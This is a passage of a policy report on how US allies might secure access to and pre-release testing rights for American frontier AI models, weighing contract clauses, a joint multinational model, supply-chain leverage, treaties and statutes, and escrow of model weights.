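These protections do not include a right to test, but an ally could add one to the same agreement. For instance, it could require the developer to provide each new model 20 working days before release, with its safeguards off and its reasoning visible, and to let the testers publish their findings. The developer could also promise to answer questions about its own test results, which would help auditors. A right to suspend payment when the developer broke these terms would also give the government a modest power to constrain the model.

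Allies could ask for testing rights through the American AI Exports Program. According to NYU DRI's *The Sovereignty Trap and Other Lessons*, officials described a track in which countries bring their requirements to the US government, which pairs them with suitable companies. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the programme also offer American open-weight models, which a buyer can audit without access to American servers.

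A testing clause would cost little compared with the contract's price, though a developer might charge for the staff time and the delay. The greater drawback is deeper dependence on American AI. IMD, a Swiss business school, warns that a future administration could use access to AI to force an ally to change its foreign policy, as Washington used access to its market in trade disputes.

Leicht replies in *Import Imperatives* that a full cut-off would destroy the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. He wrote this before the June order. After the order, he concluded in *The Moonshot* (2026) that Washington had cut allies off as a side effect of a domestic decision, without seriously considering them. This weakens his earlier argument, because the prospect of losing allies' trust can deter officials only if they think about it. He still considers access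 deals the best option for most countries.

### Building a frontier model together

Allies could avoid the problem by building a frontier model of their own. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that a group of middle-sized states could do this by pooling money, computers, researchers and data. They model the project on the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. A few core sites would do most of the work, member governments would share costs and licences, and appointed managers would make quick decisions under the members' oversight.

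The project would start with little computing power. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had known AI clusters equivalent to 79,000 H100 chips, about 7% of the American total in the same data. The blueprint relies heavily on the EU's planned gigafactories, each of which is due to have over 100,000 chips by 2027. It projects that the leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028. It contains no total budget or dated timetable.

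Leicht made a rough estimate of the whole cost in *The Moonshot*:

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to win over voters, regions and industries | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented computers and existing supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Energy and electricity grids | $13 billion |
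| American AI agents to help with the early work | $3 billion |

The total is about $500 billion, or $125 billion a year, which is roughly half a per cent of the combined annual output of the EU, Canada and Australia, the members he thinks are most likely to join. The data centres would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts, about a thousand times as much as Britain's Isambard-AI.

Leicht's figure is far higher than the blueprint's because he counts the experiments behind a model and the AI agents that do much of a developer's research, while the blueprint's figures cover single training runs and clusters. His approach is more realistic for a project that has to stay at the frontier, but he may overestimate the computing needed to reach it once. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to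 train. A single gigafactory could do that much computing in about a month, but producing an equally good model would also require researchers with Anthropic's know-how.

Getting those researchers would be difficult. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That would include a Canadian who has worked in California for years and doesn't want to leave. Leicht would offer senior researchers $5–8 million a year. He expects a first model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first clusters starting up. He thinks a frontier model is possible within two years of the project's launch. If the members launched it in January 2027, they would have a frontier model in early 2029 at best.

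Member governments could give their testers access to everything, including the weights, training records and staff, and could vote to delay or withdraw the model. But they would own the company they were supposed to check, and after spending $500 billion they would be under great pressure to release the model on time. The testers would therefore need to be independent of the project. As with an open-weight fallback, testers would learn nothing about Claude or GPT, but regulators could restrict those models more easily.

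The most serious objection is that Washington could stop the project by refusing to export the chips, or could offer one member a good deal to leave. Both papers recognise the dependence on American chips. Leicht proposes that members commit money and equipment they can't take back, and threaten to withhold supplies the American chip industry needs. He doesn't expect it to happen, because it would mean asking cautious governments for $500 billion for what they regard as a speculative bet. Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful, and argue that even a project that fell short would leave its members with better computers, data and researchers. But Leicht thinks a model that is always a few months behind wouldn't solve the problem if the best models were under tight American control, and wouldn't be necessary if they weren't.

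### Bargaining with machines, materials and memory

Leicht calls the threat to withhold supplies a "coercion shield". Nvidia's chips depend on equipment and parts from several allies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used with them, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If the allies acted together, Nvidia would have a strong interest in persuading Washington not to coerce them.

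Leicht would use this leverage to secure a continued supply of American chips for the joint project. Allies could use it to ask for testing rights instead, such as a promise that AISI and the AI Office will receive every new model before release. They might also ask for records to audit, or for a say before Washington withdraws a model. Making the threat would do allies almost no harm, but if they carried it out, ASML and SK Hynix would lose some of their best customers and Taiwan's chip industry would be damaged too.

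The countries with leverage may not want to combine it. Leicht doubts that Japan or South Korea would reliably join a coalition, because both rely on American security guarantees. Without those two countries, the allies would have ASML's machines but much less control over materials and memory chips. The United States could also retaliate, because ASML makes the light source for its machines in San Diego.

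Timing is another weakness. The June order took effect within hours, but chip factories that already have lithography machines could keep running for a long time without new ones. Withholding memory would have a quicker effect, since Nvidia can't finish its chips without it. Either threat also seems too large for disputes over model access. For example, the Dutch government seems unlikely to block ASML's exports over a model that reached AISI three weeks late.

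The Freeman Spogli Institute raises a more general objection, that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its customers find other suppliers. ASML's position looks safer than most, since nobody else has built a comparable machine. A bargain that didn't involve cutting anyone off would last longer. Washington regularly asks the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and they could ask for testing rights in return each time. Washington would then have a reason to keep its side for as long as it wanted their help.

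### Treaties and limits in law

Anthropic's contracts with foreign customers didn't protect them in June, because a company can't promise to disobey its own government. Only the United States can give a guarantee that binds American officials, and the strength of that guarantee would depend on its legal form.

A treaty would be slow to get, since two-thirds of the Senate must approve it, and it would be easier to leave than to get. In December 1978 President Carter gave a year's notice that he was ending the defence treaty with Taiwan. He didn't ask the Senate, and the Supreme Court declined to stop him. A treaty on AI access would probably also contain an exception for national security, the reason Lutnick gave in June. A notice period would still be valuable, because even 60 days' warning would let testers finish an evaluation and repeat the most important parts.

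An act of Congress would bind officials more directly. Congress set a precedent in 2023 when it told the State Department to lift licensing requirements for much of the defence trade with Australia and Britain once their export controls were comparable to America's. That exemption took effect in September 2024. Congress could similarly exempt named testing institutes from controls on AI models if they meet American security standards. The exemption would also have to cover informal requests, because otherwise the White House could again act without issuing an order, as it did in September.

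A law guaranteeing access must also be enforceable in time. In September 2020 a federal judge blocked a ban on downloading TikTok hours before it was due to start, partly because Congress had barred the president from using emergency powers against "informational materials". The judge had time to act because the government had announced the ban in advance. Lutnick's order took effect at once, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on challenging agencies in court. A useful statute would therefore need a waiting period and a right for allied institutes or the developers to sue.

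### Weights in escrow

An ally would depend less on American courts if it already had a copy of the model. In an escrow arrangement, the developer would deposit an encrypted copy of the weights in a secure data centre in, say, Britain, and the British government could open it only under agreed conditions, such as a cut-off of access. The Republic of Agora (2025) reports a similar arrangement for cloud software, in which some governments insist on local repositories of source code so that they can take over a service if they lose access. No government is known to have such an arrangement for the weights of a closed frontier model.

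The difficult part is deciding who holds the key to the encrypted weights. If only the developer held it, an American order could stop the developer from handing it over, but giving Britain the only key would require the developer to trust Britain not to open the file early. The developer and Britain could instead split the key into three shares, held by the developer, the British government and an independent agent outside the United States, so that any two could unlock the file. If a spy has a 5% chance of stealing each share in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing at least two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%, and the spy would still need the file. This protection ends when somebody opens the file, because the weights have to be readable in the computers that run them.

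Testers would also need to check that the deposited model was the one used in the commercial service, not a weaker version. They could run a fixed set of questions on the sealed copy under supervision and compare its answers with the commercial service's. Because answers can vary from run to run, testers would have to compare many of them, and they would also have to account for the commercial service's filters.

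American law would still apply to a model deposited in Britain. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the June order as covering transfers within a foreign country as well as exports. Opening the deposit during a similar ban could therefore break American law even though the file never left Britain. Washington would have to license the opening when it approved the deposit, and it could refuse to approve the next deposit. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, so a copy deposited in June would have been two versions old by November.

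Escrow can't guarantee access to the newest model, but it would make the loss from a cut-off gradual instead of sudden. Testers could study the deposited version with safeguards off and examine its internals, which AISI is not known to be able to do with any closed American model now. Auditors could check some of the developer's claims about that version, though they would still need its records. A government could also restrict the deposited version or keep using it on its own terms. The hardware would cost around $1.6 million for a model the size of Kimi K3, but guarding it against foreign intelligence services would cost much more.

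Developers would object that each deposited copy of a model gives thieves another target. The objection is strong if ten countries each hold a copy of every model, but weaker if allies share a single well-guarded site. Allies could also begin with models the developer has already replaced, which are less dangerous if stolen and still useful for research.

### What governments had adopted by December 2026

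By early December 2026, no ally was known to have a binding guarantee of access to American frontier models, for use or for testing. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, notes that the White House science office has offered partners no assurance of access independent of export licensing. The United States also had no review agency of the kind Rasser proposes, only the voluntary framework from August. In June, Leicht wrote that nobody had ever really tried to build a sovereign frontier model.

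An American trusted-partner programme gives member companies access to the most advanced models before the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports widespread uncertainty about it. The G7 talks are not known to have produced a scheme for countries. The European Commission's July action plan on cybersecurity and AI promises "structured mechanisms" for secure access, according to the German Marshall Fund. The Commission can't create these without the cooperation of developers and, for the strongest models, the US government.

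Allies have meanwhile given Washington more of what it wants. In November, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and five other countries joined the United States in the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Better protection of models abroad would remove one of the main American reasons for withholding them, so allies could reasonably have asked for testing rights in return, but they are not known to have received any.

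The security ministers of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand came closest to a joint promise when they met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. According to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they committed to working with industry on "timely access to frontier models", but they set no deadlines and named no testing bodies. Within about two weeks, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only. The October reversal reported in The Straits Times was not a firmer guarantee, because developers are not obliged to share their models with AISI and the administration could change its mind again.
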